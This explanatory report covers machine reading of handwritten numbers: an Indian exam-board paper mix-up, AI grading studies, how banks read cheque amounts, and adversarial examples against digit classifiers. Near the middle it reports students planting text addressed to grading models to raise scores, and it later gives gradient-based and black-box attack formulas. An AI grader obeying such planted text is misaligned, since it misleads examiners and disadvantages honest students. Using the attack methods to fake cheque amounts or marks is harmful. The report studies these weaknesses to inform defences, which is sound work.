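The best-documented recent mix-up happened in India and apparently involved no handwriting recognition. In 2026 the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), a national exam board, began marking its Class 12 school-leaving exams on screen. Staff labelled each answer book with a secret code, scanned it and uploaded it for an examiner to mark. Financial Express' *CBSE re-evaluation row* (2026) reports a total of over 9.8 million answer books from more than 1.8 million students. About 13,000 books were illegible on screen, so examiners marked them by hand.

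Vedant Shrivastava got an unexpectedly low physics mark and asked for the scan of his paper. The handwriting was not his, and the paper did not contain the questions he had attempted. The board admitted the error and sent him the right paper, as The Telegraph India's *‘Answer sheet swap’ hint in handwriting mismatch sparks CBSE evaluation row* reports. His mark rose from 65 to 74 (Deekonda, 2026, *'Not Even A Single Mark Increased', Says CBSE Class 12 Student Vedant*). A second student, who had scored 11 out of 70 in chemistry, also said the scan showed someone else's writing.

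The press reports do not establish what went wrong with the physics paper. The fault could lie in the coding, the scanning or the upload, and nothing suggests that a machine misread a handwritten number. But a misread student number would have the same effect, and the student would find the error just as hard to notice, because a mark of 65 looks plausible to someone who hasn't seen the paper.

### Adding up an examiner's marks

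When examiners mark on paper, they write a number beside each answer, and the numbers then have to be added up. *ScoreReader* (Wang, Jing and Cui, 2024) describes software that does this. The software uses differences in colour to separate the handwritten marks from the rest of the page, then reads them with a version of Yolo, the object-finding network that Hochuli and colleagues used for digit strings. It calculated scores with 95.2% accuracy.

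If that figure applies to whole papers, about one total in 21 is wrong. An exam board could not accept that error rate without a check. Real papers may be harder to read, because the researchers built their test set from NIST's digits, the collection behind MNIST, whereas an examiner's marks can overlap the student's writing. Knowing the maximum mark for each question would catch some errors, such as a 7 on a question worth five marks. But on a question worth ten, a 1 misread as a 7 would pass this check and give the student six extra marks.

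With on-screen marking, no machine has to read a handwritten mark. CBSE examiners choose each mark from a drop-down menu that stops at the question's maximum, and the software adds them up, according to The Telegraph India's *Central Board of Secondary Education begins on-screen marking for Class XII* (2026). An examiner can still pick the wrong number from the menu, just as they could write the wrong one with a pen.

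### Checking short answers

Machines routinely check numerical answers mainly in homework. According to its App Store description (猿辅导, *小猿AI*), the Chinese app Xiaoyuan Kousuan, now called Xiaoyuan AI, marks a photographed page in one second and handles over 100 types of maths question. A parent or teacher can look at the same page, and a wrong tick does little harm.

The most detailed recent study of machine-read exams uses letters instead of digits. Hartwig Grabowski of Offenburg University in Germany tested the method on 61 exams with 3,141 answers (*Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, 2026). Each exam page has a small printed table where students enter each answer as a single capital letter. They can still work through long problems on paper, but the machine only has to read the table.

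An earlier system based on YOLO read 90.9% of the answers correctly. It often failed when students wrote outside the boxes or crossed something out. One letter written above the table could shift every answer after it into the wrong column. An F whose stem touched the bottom line of its box looked like an E. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a multimodal model, handled most of these cases and read 97.6% of the answers correctly. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 97.8%.

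Grabowski then gave the models the correct answers along with the image, hoping that they would reject fewer correct answers. This worked, but the models also accepted more wrong ones:

| Model | Correct answers marked wrong, without key | Correct answers marked wrong, with key | Wrong answers accepted, without key | Wrong answers accepted, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52 | 14 | 1 | 11 |
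| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 | 12 | 1 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 137 | 37 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 144 | 27 | 5 | 80 |
| Grok-4.3 | 239 | 39 | 1 | 193 |

With the answer key, Grok-4.3 accepted about a quarter of all the wrong answers. The key contains no information about what the student wrote, but it favours one reading, which makes the model more likely to give the point. Software that checks numerical answers would face the same problem if it used the key to decide between a 1 and a 7. Checking student numbers against a class list is different, because the list rules out impossible numbers without favouring any particular student.

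Grabowski chose Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and gave it the key, which raised its accuracy to 98.4%. Under a sample grading scale, three of the 61 students would get a worse grade than they deserved, four a better one, and 54 the right one. The three lowered grades would each drop by the smallest possible step, and none would become a fail. Without the key, twelve students would get a worse grade and none a better one.

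Under the proposed system, each student would receive the marked result by email and could complain if an error had lowered their grade. Grabowski argues that this makes fully automatic marking defensible. It seems a reasonable way to deal with the three students who lost out, provided they check, but the four who gained have no reason to report the error. Running the model with and without the key, and sending disagreements to a person, would catch many of the errors in students' favour. Grabowski considers this unnecessary because such errors are rare and lenient. That may be right for honest students, but skipping the comparison loses the check that would matter most if somebody were trying to gain marks.

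### Grading whole solutions

A model that grades a worked solution has to read the handwriting as well as judge the reasoning, and a small misreading can matter a lot. For example, the cube root of 2 is about 1.26 and 3 times the square root of 2 is about 4.24, but in handwriting the two may differ only in the size and position of the 3. *Pensieve Grader* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier AI models confused them.

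Yang and colleagues work for the company that makes Pensieve, a commercial grading platform. By 2025 it had graded more than 300,000 answers at over 20 institutions, and use peaked around midterm and final exams. Pensieve transcribes each answer, applies the instructor's marking scheme and labels each grade as high, medium or low confidence. Instructors can accept the AI's grades for homework and, for exams, review every grade below high confidence.

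The high-confidence grades agreed with the instructor's 95.4% of the time, ranging from 93.5% in mathematics to 97.5% in chemistry. So about one in 22 of the grades that an instructor might skip differed from the instructor's. The figure does not separate misread handwriting from poor judgement. The company also says that Pensieve cuts grading time by 65%, but this estimate comes from a formula that assumes instructors will check only about 5% of the high-confidence grades.

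In *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Perš, Muhovič and colleagues tested a more elaborate system at the University of Ljubljana. The lecturer writes out a perfect solution by hand, and a model turns it into a text summary. Three separate runs of a model then grade each student's paper against the summary, and a fourth combines their results. The researchers developed the system on one course, then tested it unchanged on a short quiz from another course of about 15 students. The quiz included a hand-drawn circuit.

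With GPT-5.2, the system's marks differed from the lecturer's by an average of 7.8 points out of 100, and were about as likely to be too high as too low. Without the perfect solution, the average difference rose to 10.2 points, and the system gave 6.4 points too many on average. A difference of eight points can easily change a grade. However, two lecturers might also disagree by several points, and the researchers had only one lecturer's marks for comparison.

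The system sends a paper to a person if the three runs differ by at least 40 points, which happened for about 17% of papers. This limit is very loose, since runs that gave 40, 60 and 79 would not trigger a review. A lower limit would catch more errors but send more papers to the lecturer.

The researchers also found that a model occasionally invented an answer where the student had left the space blank, so they added a separate step that first checks which questions have an answer. To identify the student, the model picks a registration number from a list of everyone taking the exam. A person steps in if the software cannot find a number in the model's output, but this check would miss a wrong number chosen from the list. None of this affected official grades, because the lecturers marked every paper themselves.

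Some institutions have kept handwriting out of AI grading. The University of Zurich's *Practical Considerations on Handwriting Recognition* explains that students write badly under stress, add corrections and arrows, and continue answers on other pages. One misread word can change the meaning of an answer. The university therefore began with typed exams only, though it expects newer models to read handwriting better.

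Ravindran writes in *AI in Assessment* that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the sole marker in regulated qualifications. Ravindran also warns that adding a person at the end of an automated process can create false assurance. Even in a task as simple as confirming student numbers, a tired marker who has clicked "confirm" on 100 correct matches may not look closely at the next one.

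Schools can test AI marking on mock exams without breaking Ofqual's rule. Edexec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns* reports that Wensleydale School has tried it on longer written answers in mocks, with teachers still marking the same papers. Each long answer costs about 45p to process, and so far the trial has given teachers more work.

### What could someone gain?

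A student could try to write an answer that the machine would accept and a person would not. The simplest way is to write a character that could pass for either of two answers. A human marker may refuse to give the point, while a model with the answer key may read the character as the correct answer. Grabowski's experiment showed that models tend to err in the student's favour on ordinary wrong answers. Those students were not trying to fool the models, so the study does not show how well a deliberate attempt would work. The gain would be small, since the Offenburg exams had about 51 answers each and one extra correct answer is worth around 2% if all count equally. The student would also have to write the character by hand, under supervision and without seeing how the model responds.

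A student would gain far more by getting credit for somebody else's paper. A weak student could alter the number on a strong student's paper so that the machine misreads it as the weak student's number. They would need access to that paper, and their own paper would then have to go to the strong student or disappear. Two students working together could write each other's numbers without any misread. A person who checks the written name could catch either method. The Indian case shows that a paper can go to the wrong student by accident, but there seems to be no published experiment on causing this by altering a handwritten student number.

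Tricking a machine into misreading a total is also only a theoretical possibility. An examiner who wants to help a student can award a higher mark, which is easier than writing a low mark that a machine will misread. An outsider would have to get to the paper between marking and scanning. Computer systems are a more obvious target. According to Financial Express, CBSE partly blamed "several attempts of unauthorised interference" for problems with its website for requesting answer books, but those attempts had nothing to do with handwriting.

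A student can raise a grade by including text addressed to the grading model, at least when the answers are typed. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) found in *Important You should give me full credits!* that such text raised the score in 56.9% of attempts on average across five models, and that defences reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), such text added an average of 6.43 points to Estonian school-leaving essays marked out of 27. That test used a simple grading prompt with no protection, so a well-designed system should resist such text better.

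A model that reads handwritten exam answers might also follow an instruction that a student writes on the page. Better handwriting recognition would not prevent this, because the model would have read the words correctly and its mistake would be to follow them. The student would risk being caught, since anyone who looks at the page can see the instruction, and the exam board may keep a scan of it.

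In October 2024, adults in China used scripts to win arithmetic contests on Xiaoyuan Kousuan, a children's homework app. This well-known case of cheating is sometimes taken as an example of fooling a handwriting reader. The app showed two numbers, and players had to draw a "greater than" or "less than" sign between them as fast as they could. One programmer's post, *大学生爆肝VS小学生小猿搜题* (the title contrasts exhausted university students with primary-school pupils), describes a script that answered a question about every half second.

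These scripts used machine reading to cheat. They read the printed numbers from the screen, worked out which was larger and drew the correct sign. The app read the sign correctly but wrongly accepted a computer program's answers as a child's.

### Appeals, re-marking and kept scans

A student who suspects an error needs to see what the examiner or machine read. CBSE charges 100 rupees, a little over a dollar, for a scan of each marked answer book. Without his scan, Vedant Shrivastava would have known only that his mark was lower than he expected.

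Before the exams, the board's examination controller said in The Indian Express' *On-screen marking for CBSE Class 12 exams 2026* (2026) that on-screen marking would remove the need for checks after the results, because software would eliminate errors in adding up marks. But correct addition does not help a student whose total comes from someone else's paper. By 23 May the board had received 294,000 applications covering 856,000 answer books, nearly 9% of the total. Many of these students were presumably simply disappointed with their marks, so the number is a poor measure of how many errors there were.

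Students complained of blurred and missing pages in the scans. In June the board began letting students inspect the physical answer book if a check had left their marks unchanged, according to *CBSE Introduces Big Change* (Sruti, 2026). Keeping the paper is also a good defence against deliberately caused misreadings, since a person can examine the original ink instead of the image that the machine misread.

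The marks on a scanned CBSE answer sheet may add up to more than the final score because the board ignores extra answers when a student attempts too many questions (Free Press Journal, *CBSE Clarifies Doubts Over Mark Discrepancies In Scanned Answer Sheets*, 2026). A student who checks the total without knowing this rule could mistake a correct score for an error.

Appeals also have deadlines. In August India's Supreme Court declined to order CBSE to reopen its re-evaluation website, partly because that could bring many new claims (The New Indian Express, *SC declines reopening of CBSE re-evaluation portal for class 12 answer sheets*, 2026). In September the Delhi High Court rejected a students' union petition alleging widespread irregularities and said that students must bring their complaints individually (Thapliyal, *CBSE On-Screen Marking*, 2026). A student who doesn't notice a misread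 in time may therefore be unable to get it corrected, and one whose wrong mark looks plausible may never ask for the scan.

Appeals are even less likely to uncover a misread that helps a student, whether accidental or deliberate. If Bruno receives Amina's excellent mark, Amina will probably complain, and the board can trace the paper. But when a machine accepts a wrong answer, nobody notices a loss. To find those errors, an exam board has to re-mark a random sample of papers, including some from students who are happy with their results.

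## How do banks read the amount on a cheque?

A cheque is a written order to a bank to pay a sum of money to a named person or company. The payer writes the sum twice, in figures (the courtesy amount) and in words (the legal amount). If a bank's software reads both amounts, it can catch many of its own mistakes by comparing them. Envelopes and exam papers rarely allow such a direct check.

### The printed and handwritten parts

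The bank prints its name, the cheque number and the account number on each cheque, and the customer adds the date, the payee, the amount in figures and in words, and a signature. *Extraction of handwritten areas from colored image of bank checks* (2011) describes this layout for Tunisian cheques, which follow a central bank standard. The standard reserves a white band 16 millimetres high along the bottom of the cheque for machines.

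The characters in this band have a fixed shape, and the printer uses magnetic ink so a machine can read them even under a stamp or signature. The system is called magnetic ink character recognition (MICR). The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, helped introduce it in the 1950s, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). On an American cheque, the MICR line includes the account number and a nine-digit routing number that identifies the bank.

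The routing number has a built-in check. A machine multiplies its nine digits by 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 1, 3, 7 and 1 in turn, and the results must add up to a multiple of ten. For 011000015, the sum is 7 + 1 + 7 + 5 = 20. If the machine reads the final 5 as a 6, the sum is 21 and it can reject the number. One wrong digit cannot change the sum by a multiple of ten, so the check catches every single-digit error.

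A handwritten amount has no such protection, since $740 is as valid a sum as $140.

### From photograph to payment

Suppose a customer receives a cheque for $140.00, photographs it with the bank's app and types in 140.00. The app first has to decide whether the photograph is good enough. A patent that Mitek Systems, a maker of mobile deposit software, filed in 2008 sets out one way to do this (Google Patents' *Methods for mobile image capture and processing of checks*). It calculates a focus score by multiplying three numbers:

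focus score = largest brightness jump between neighbouring pixels × brightness range × pixel spacing

The brightness range is the gap between the average brightness of the lightest pixels and that of the darkest. In a sharp picture, the edge of a pen stroke goes from light to dark within a pixel or two, so the largest jump in brightness is large. Blur spreads the same change over many pixels. If the largest jump falls from 150 to 30 and nothing else changes, the score falls to a fifth, and the app can ask for another photograph.

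The software then looks for the four edges of the cheque. People rarely hold the phone exactly level, so the cheque usually appears as a lopsided four-sided shape. The software favours shapes two to three times as long as they are high, and stretches the best candidate into a rectangle.

The software still has to work out the scale of the photograph, which depends on how close the phone was to the cheque. It uses the MICR line, whose characters have a standard size. If they should be 18 pixels wide at 200 dots per inch and the software measures 27, it shrinks the whole image by a third. A cheque 1,800 pixels long in the photograph becomes 1,200 pixels long, which is right for a six-inch cheque. The result has the same modest resolution as a scanned cheque, however good the phone's camera is. Finally, the software converts the resized image to black and white, and outputs both that version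 and a grey one.

One reader now looks for the courtesy amount and classifies its digits. It must handle odd handwriting. In *CARLAR Influence*, Choi and colleagues show a cheque with an unusual gap between the dollar sign and the number, a European-style 7, and an amount written in strokes too thick to read.

A second reader works on the legal amount. Joined-up words are harder to separate into characters than figures are, but about thirty English words cover nearly every amount, and only some sequences make sense, which rules out readings such as "one hundred forty twelve". The reader can therefore match whole words against a short list, much as postal software matches a street name. Americans usually write the cents as a fraction, such as 50/100, so both readers process figures for that part of the amount.

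The software can then compare three amounts. Banks set their own rules for what happens next, but a cautious system might treat four invented cases like this:

| Figures, as read | Words, as read | Typed by customer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140.00 | 140.00 | 140.00 | accept |
| 140.00 | 140.00 | 410.00 | ask the customer to check the amount |
| 740.00 | 140.00 | 140.00 | reject, and send to a person |
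| 740.00 | unreadable | 740.00 | reject, and send to a person |

It is safer to let the typed amount cause a rejection but never settle a disagreement between the readers. In the third case, this means not accepting $140, even though two of the three amounts agree and $140 would usually be right. The customer has an interest in the result, and if the bank accepted any two matching amounts, a dishonest customer could type a false amount and have it accepted when just one reader made the same error.

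The software should read the cheque before it looks at the amount the customer typed. In Grabowski's exam experiment, models that had the answer key were much more likely to accept a wrong answer. A cheque reader that uses the typed amount to choose between a 1 and a 7 could similarly accept a wrong amount, and comparing the two amounts afterwards would then do little to catch the error.

A person who reviews the cheque normally sees the photograph, because the customer still has the paper. If a shadow hides a stroke, the reviewer may have to ask for a new picture. Once a person or machine has settled the amount, the bank sends it to the paying bank as a number, together with the image. As with the barcode on a letter, later machines can use that number without reading the handwriting again. Wagstaff points out that if the number is too high, the writer of the cheque could be overdrawn.

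### Why two readers are better than one

For a wrong amount to get past the comparison, both readers have to fail, and they have to fail in the same way. The chance of this is the product of three probabilities:

P(misread) = P(figures wrong) × P(words wrong, if the figures are) × P(same wrong amount, if both are wrong)

Suppose that the courtesy reader gets 4% of cheques wrong and the legal reader 6%, that their mistakes are independent, and that when both fail, they produce the same wrong amount one time in fifty. Neither reader rejects anything by itself. These numbers are invented, although 4% is close to the error rates in Wagstaff's test of cheque amounts. Out of 10,000 cheques, the average result is:

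| Outcome | Cheques | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers right | 9,024 | accepted, right |
| Only the figures wrong | 376 | reject |
| Only the words wrong | 576 | reject |
| Both wrong, with different amounts | 23.5 | reject |
| Both wrong, with the same amount | 0.5 | **misread** |

A bank that used the courtesy reader alone would misread 400 of these cheques. With both readers, it misreads one in about 20,000, but it rejects 976 cheques, including 576 that the courtesy reader had read correctly. The bank therefore needs about 2.4 human reviews for each misread it avoids.

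One in fifty is a guess, but there is good reason to expect a low number, because numbers that look alike in figures usually look different in words. A 1 with a long flag at the top can pass for a 7, but "one hundred forty" doesn't look much like "seven hundred forty". Similarly, "fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse in a hurried hand, but 15 and 50 are not. A few pairs are easy to confuse in both forms, such as 50 and 60, since an untidy 5 can resemble a 6 and "fifty" can resemble "sixty".

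The assumption that the two readers' errors are independent is much weaker. Both readers work from the same photograph of the same person's handwriting, so whatever makes the figures hard to read often affects the words too. Suppose that nine cheques in ten are easy and each reader gets 2% of those wrong, while on the rest the courtesy reader fails on 22% and the legal reader on 42%. The overall error rates are still 4% and 6%, but both readers now fail on 96 cheques in 10,000, four times as many as before, and misreads rise from 0.5 to about 2 in 10,000.

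That is still 200 times better than one reader alone. Most of the remaining protection comes from the third probability, the chance that two failures produce the same amount. Pushing both readers towards the same wrong amount therefore does far more damage than making each of them slightly less accurate.

### The cheque reader of the 1990s

The best-known automatic cheque reader used only the courtesy amount. Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou and colleagues at AT&T, Bell Labs and NCR, a company that makes banking machines, developed it in the 1990s and published a full description in 1998. *Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition* (Bottou and Le Cun, 2005) gives a shorter account.

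The main problem was that the software had to locate the amount before reading it, but couldn't reliably identify which patch of ink was the amount without reading it. One example is a business cheque for $3.45 that also carries the words "not to exceed $10,000.00". Software that chose a patch before reading it could cause the bank to pay the wrong amount.

The system instead kept many possibilities open until the end. It started with a list of places where the amount might be. For each place, it listed many possible ways to cut the ink into pieces, as in the classical method, and the characters each piece might be. It then removed the sequences that broke the rules for writing an amount and chose the best-scoring one remaining. These lists grow very quickly, so the software stored them as a network of branching paths in which alternatives shared their common parts. This let it find the best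 path without checking every one separately.

A convolutional network scored the characters. An ordinary classifier's scores add up to one, so when it receives the right-hand half of an 8, it still has to divide the full total among the characters it knows, and 3 may get most of it. The system would then give a bad cut a high score. Bottou and LeCun therefore dropped the requirement that the scores add up to one at each step. A meaningless scrap of ink could then score badly as every character, which counted against the cut that produced it.

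The researchers trained the network on 500,000 labelled images of characters. They had only a few thousand images of whole cheques, but these were enough to tune the last layer of the network and the weight given to the grammar, so that the parts worked well together.

On 646 business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and misread 1%. The previous system read 68% correctly, rejected 31% and also misread 1%. At these rates, the new system leaves 140,000 fewer cheques in every million for a person to read. It misread one in 83 of the cheques it accepted.

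These results are for printed amounts. A related system, using an earlier and more limited version of the method, handled personal cheques, where the amount is easier to find but much harder to read. Banks at the time considered a reader worth buying if it could read half of all cheques and misread no more than 1%.

NCR built the system into its machines, and several American banks began using it in June 1996. The same researchers say in some accounts that it read millions of cheques a day and in others that it read millions a month. Americans wrote 42.6 billion cheques in 2000, or about 170 million per working day, so millions a day would be at least one or two per cent of the country's cheques, while millions a month would be a small fraction of one per cent.

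### Replacing the paper with an image

Machines could now read the amount, but the cheque still had to travel to the paying bank, which was entitled to ask for the original. That changed with the Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act (Check 21), which became law on 28 October 2003 and took effect a year later. According to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions about Check 21*, the Act created the "substitute check", a paper copy with the same legal force as the original. The first bank could now keep the original and send an image, and any later bank that still wanted paper received a substitute.

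Most banks soon agreed to exchange only images. The Federal Reserve had 48 cheque-processing centres in 1979 and has had only one since 2010. Mobile deposit also depends on image exchange, because a photograph is of little use if the bank still needs the original cheque.

Britain started exchanging cheque images in October 2017. A cheque paid in on one weekday now clears by the end of the next, whereas the paper system took up to six weekdays. India began in 2008, but its banks exchanged images in batches until October 2025, and a cheque could take two working days to clear. They now send images continuously during the day, and the paying bank has until the evening to accept or refuse each cheque. If it does neither, the cheque counts as accepted. A second stage, which would give the paying bank three hours, was due in January 2026, but the Reserve Bank of India postponed it shortly beforehand.

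Faster clearing is good for customers, but it leaves less time for a person to review a doubtful cheque. India's rule also means a bank with a backlog of rejects may pay cheques that nobody has looked at.

### How many cheques are left?

Americans made 9.2 billion cheque payments in 2024, worth $24.45 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)* (2026).

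| Year | Cheques (billions) | Total value ($ trillions) | Average cheque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 42.6 | about 40 | $945 |
| 2015 | 17.0 | 26.05 | $1,533 |
| 2018 | 13.5 | 25.02 | $1,854 |
| 2021 | 11.0 | 26.37 | $2,386 |
| 2024 | 9.2 | 24.45 | $2,653 |

The number of cheques has almost halved since 2015, but their total value has fallen by only 6%. Cheques now make up 4% of non-cash payments and 17% of their value. The average cheque is worth more than it was in 2015, so misreading a digit can be a more expensive mistake.

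Nearly all cheque processing now seems to depend on images. The Federal Reserve offers more than 240 variations of its cheque services, the "vast majority" of which involve electronic data and images, according to the Federal Register notice. The July results do not include national figures for the share of cheques deposited as images or the share deposited by phone.

The number of handwritten cheques is also unclear. Businesses accounted for more than three-quarters of the value of commercial cheques in 2021, and many of them print their cheques. Consumers reported writing an average of one cheque a month in 2023. With roughly 260 million adults, that comes to about three billion a year, or a third of the total. Some of those are printed, and some small businesses write theirs by hand, so three billion is a rough estimate of the number handwritten. If banks misread one in 10,000 of them,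 that would be 300,000 misread cheques a year.

Most people who write cheques are older. About 63% of Americans aged 65 or over had written one in the previous month, compared with 4% of those aged 18 to 24. But older people are using them less too, with cheques falling from 11% of their payments in 2015 to 6% in 2024. Consumers used cheques for 53% of their payments to builders, plumbers and electricians in 2017, and for 27% in 2024.

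### Will the Federal Reserve stop processing them?

The Federal Reserve, a central bank, also clears cheques in competition with private companies. It processed nearly 3.0 billion commercial cheques in 2024, down from 5.7 billion a decade earlier. By law it has to recover the costs of the service from the banks that use it. Those costs were $104.5 million in 2024, and most of them are now fixed, so the cost per cheque rises as the number of cheques falls. The equipment is also ageing and will soon need expensive work.

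In December 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked the public what it should do and outlined four options: carry on without new investment and accept more breakdowns, simplify the service, wind most of it down, or pay for an upgrade and charge more.

The simpler service could affect what happens after a misread. The Federal Reserve currently helps banks resolve 23 common kinds of discrepancy, which presumably include a payment that doesn't match the amount on the cheque. Under the second option, it might deal only with errors it caused itself. Banks would have to sort out the rest between themselves, which would probably be slower and harder for small banks.

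Bowman (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, objected in *Statement on the Request for Information and Comment* that the consultation seemed to favour ending the service, even though cheques still accounted for about 21% of the value of noncash payments in 2021. She also argued that ending the service would be an inefficient way to deal with cheque fraud. In March, however, two bank trade associations recommended phasing out the service over the long term and dropping some paper services sooner, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, CBA offer plan for Fed to wind down paper check services* (2026).

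So far, the Federal Reserve has kept its cheque service but reduced it and raised its prices. On 12 November 2026 it announced that cheque prices would rise by an average of 5.4% in January, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Raises Check Fees as Businesses Keep Writing Them*. From May, it will stop processing cheques for 39 hours each weekend, up from 16. It had already decided to stop processing foreign cheques, with 4 December 2026 as the end date according to Global News' *U.S. Federal Reserve is about to stop processing Canadian cheques*.

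The Federal Reserve's charge for repairing a rejected item will go up from 30 to 36 cents. If correcting a misread costs a bank $20, the increase lowers the threshold, 1 − *R*/*M*, from 98.5% to 98.2%. The threshold would rise to 99.93% if the bank stood to lose the amount of the error, which averaged about $550 per misread for one model in Wagstaff's test. Most rejects go to a bank's own staff or contractors, so this charge is only a rough guide to what a reject costs.

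Banks would still read cheques by machine even if the Federal Reserve stopped clearing them entirely. The bank that takes the deposit normally determines the amount before it sends the image anywhere, and it could send the image through a private clearing company instead. The number of cheques will fall because people choose to pay in other ways. The national total fell by 5.9% a year between 2021 and 2024, and at that rate it would still be about 6.4 billion in 2030. The decline may be speeding up, since PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve received 8.7% fewer commercial cheques in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier.

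## How can a written number be altered so that a machine misreads it?

An adversarial example is an altered image that a machine misreads while a person still reads the original number. This differs from ordinary forgery, in which someone turns a 1 into a 7 with a pen and a person who checks the paper also reads a 7. Researchers have been making adversarial examples of handwritten digits since 2013, nearly always by editing the image file instead of the paper.

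### Why a small change can be enough

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 pixels, so 784 brightness values describe it completely. If an image had only two pixels, you could plot every possible image as a point on a sheet of paper, with one pixel's value as the distance across and the other's as the distance up. In the same way, an image with 784 pixels is a point in a space with 784 dimensions, and changing the image slightly moves that point a short distance.

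A digit classifier divides this space into ten regions, one for each digit, and reads an image as the digit whose region it falls in. Training shifts the borders until nearly all the training images are in the correct region. It doesn't ensure that the borders match human judgement, and the border with the region for 1 can run very close to an image that anybody would read as a 7. A small change in the right direction then moves the image into the region for 1.

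Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered slightly so that a network misreads them, and made one from every image they tried. One of their networks misread only 1.64% of the MNIST test digits. Yet on a scale from 0 (blank paper) to 1 (full ink), a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel was enough to make it misread every digit it had been trained on. Random changes of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, because random changes almost never form the particular pattern needed to cause one.

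Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier only has to tell 3s from 7s. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers 7 if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and a particular 7 has a total of 2 (these numbers are invented). If somebody changes every pixel by 0.1, always in the direction that lowers the total, it falls by

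784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92,

which takes it to −1.92, and the classifier answers 3. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by only √784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.14.

No pixel has changed much in either case, but small changes can add up to more in an image with many pixels. In a test on a real classifier of this simple type, changes of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like this simple sum to have the same weakness.

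### The fast gradient sign method

To find the right direction for a neural network, an attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a one-line formula for this, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered one.
- *y* is the correct digit.
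- *θ* stands for the network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.
- *J* is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. It is close to zero when the correct digit scores nearly 1, and it grows as that score falls.
- ∇ₓ *J* is the gradient of the loss. It has one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly.
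- "sign" keeps only the direction of each of these numbers, as +1 or −1 (or 0 if the pixel has no effect).
- *ε* is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

If a pixel has the value 0.40, its gradient is −0.003 and *ε* is 0.1, the new value is 0.30. A gradient of −3 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the gradient's sign. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full *ε*, in the direction that increases the machine's error.

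A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, since the best direction changes along the way. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tried both methods on a small convolutional network that read 98.63% of the MNIST test digits correctly:

| Largest change per pixel (*ε*) | Digits misread after one step | Digits misread after 20 small steps |
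|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 15.4% | 24.9% |
| 0.15 | 39.8% | 67.5% |
| 0.20 | 72.1% | 94.0% |
| 0.30 | 98.3% | 99.6% |

An ordinary digit network is therefore still easy to mislead, more than a decade after the discovery. The changes are visible, though. At 0.15, grey speckle covers a digit that was clean ink on blank paper, although a person can still read it easily. *Adversarial Ink* (2023) describes a less obvious attack that changes only how dark the ink is. In its main illustration, the network reads an altered 7 on a clean background as an 8.

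A confidence threshold stops some of these misreads. In one example from Hummel and colleagues, a 7 that had scored 0.9986 was read as a 1 with a score of 0.71 after it was altered, so a system with a threshold of 0.90 would reject it. But wrong answers can also score very highly. One network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

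### What the attacker wants and what they know

The formula above is for an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted misreading, the attacker chooses the wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out the two versions side by side. The targeted one replaces the correct digit *y* with the chosen digit *t*, and the plus sign with a minus:

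x′ = x − ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t))

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the digit that the machine should read and alters the image to reduce the loss for that digit, instead of increasing the loss for the correct one. This is usually harder, because the smallest change that causes a misread may produce a different digit from the one chosen. An untargeted misread could be enough to delay a letter. But somebody paying in a cheque for $140 would gain nothing if the bank read it as $110, so they would need at least some control over the result.

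An attacker's chances also depend on how much they know about the reader. Suppose the image shows the number 7410:

| Access | What the attacker can get |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge | every parameter of the model, and so the exact gradient |
| Scores | 7410: 0.93; 1410: 0.04; 7910: 0.01 |
| Answer only | 7410 |
| No access | nothing from this reader, only from a different model |

The gradient sign method needs full knowledge of the model, but a black-box attack uses only what the model returns. If that includes scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by trial and error, making a small change and checking whether the score for 7410 went up or down. If the model returns only its answer, most small changes leave that answer the same, so the search is much slower.

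An attacker with no access to the target model can alter an image to mislead a different model and hope that it also misleads the target. Szegedy and colleagues tried this with two similar networks. Of the digits altered to mislead the first, 20.3% also misled the second, but only 6.6% of those altered to mislead the second also misled the first. Results on newer networks vary even more. In *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026) altered handwritten Arabic characters to mislead one network and tested them on four others. On one collection of characters, accuracy fell from 98% to 85% for a network called MobileNet, but from 98% to 11% for ShuffleNet, a similarly small network.

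### Flipping pixels in black and white

Many document readers binarise an image before reading it, making each pixel either black or white. Changing a pixel's brightness by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, usually has no effect because the software still rounds the pixel to the same colour. The attacker can only flip a pixel or leave it alone, so the natural measure of an attack's size is the number of flipped pixels.

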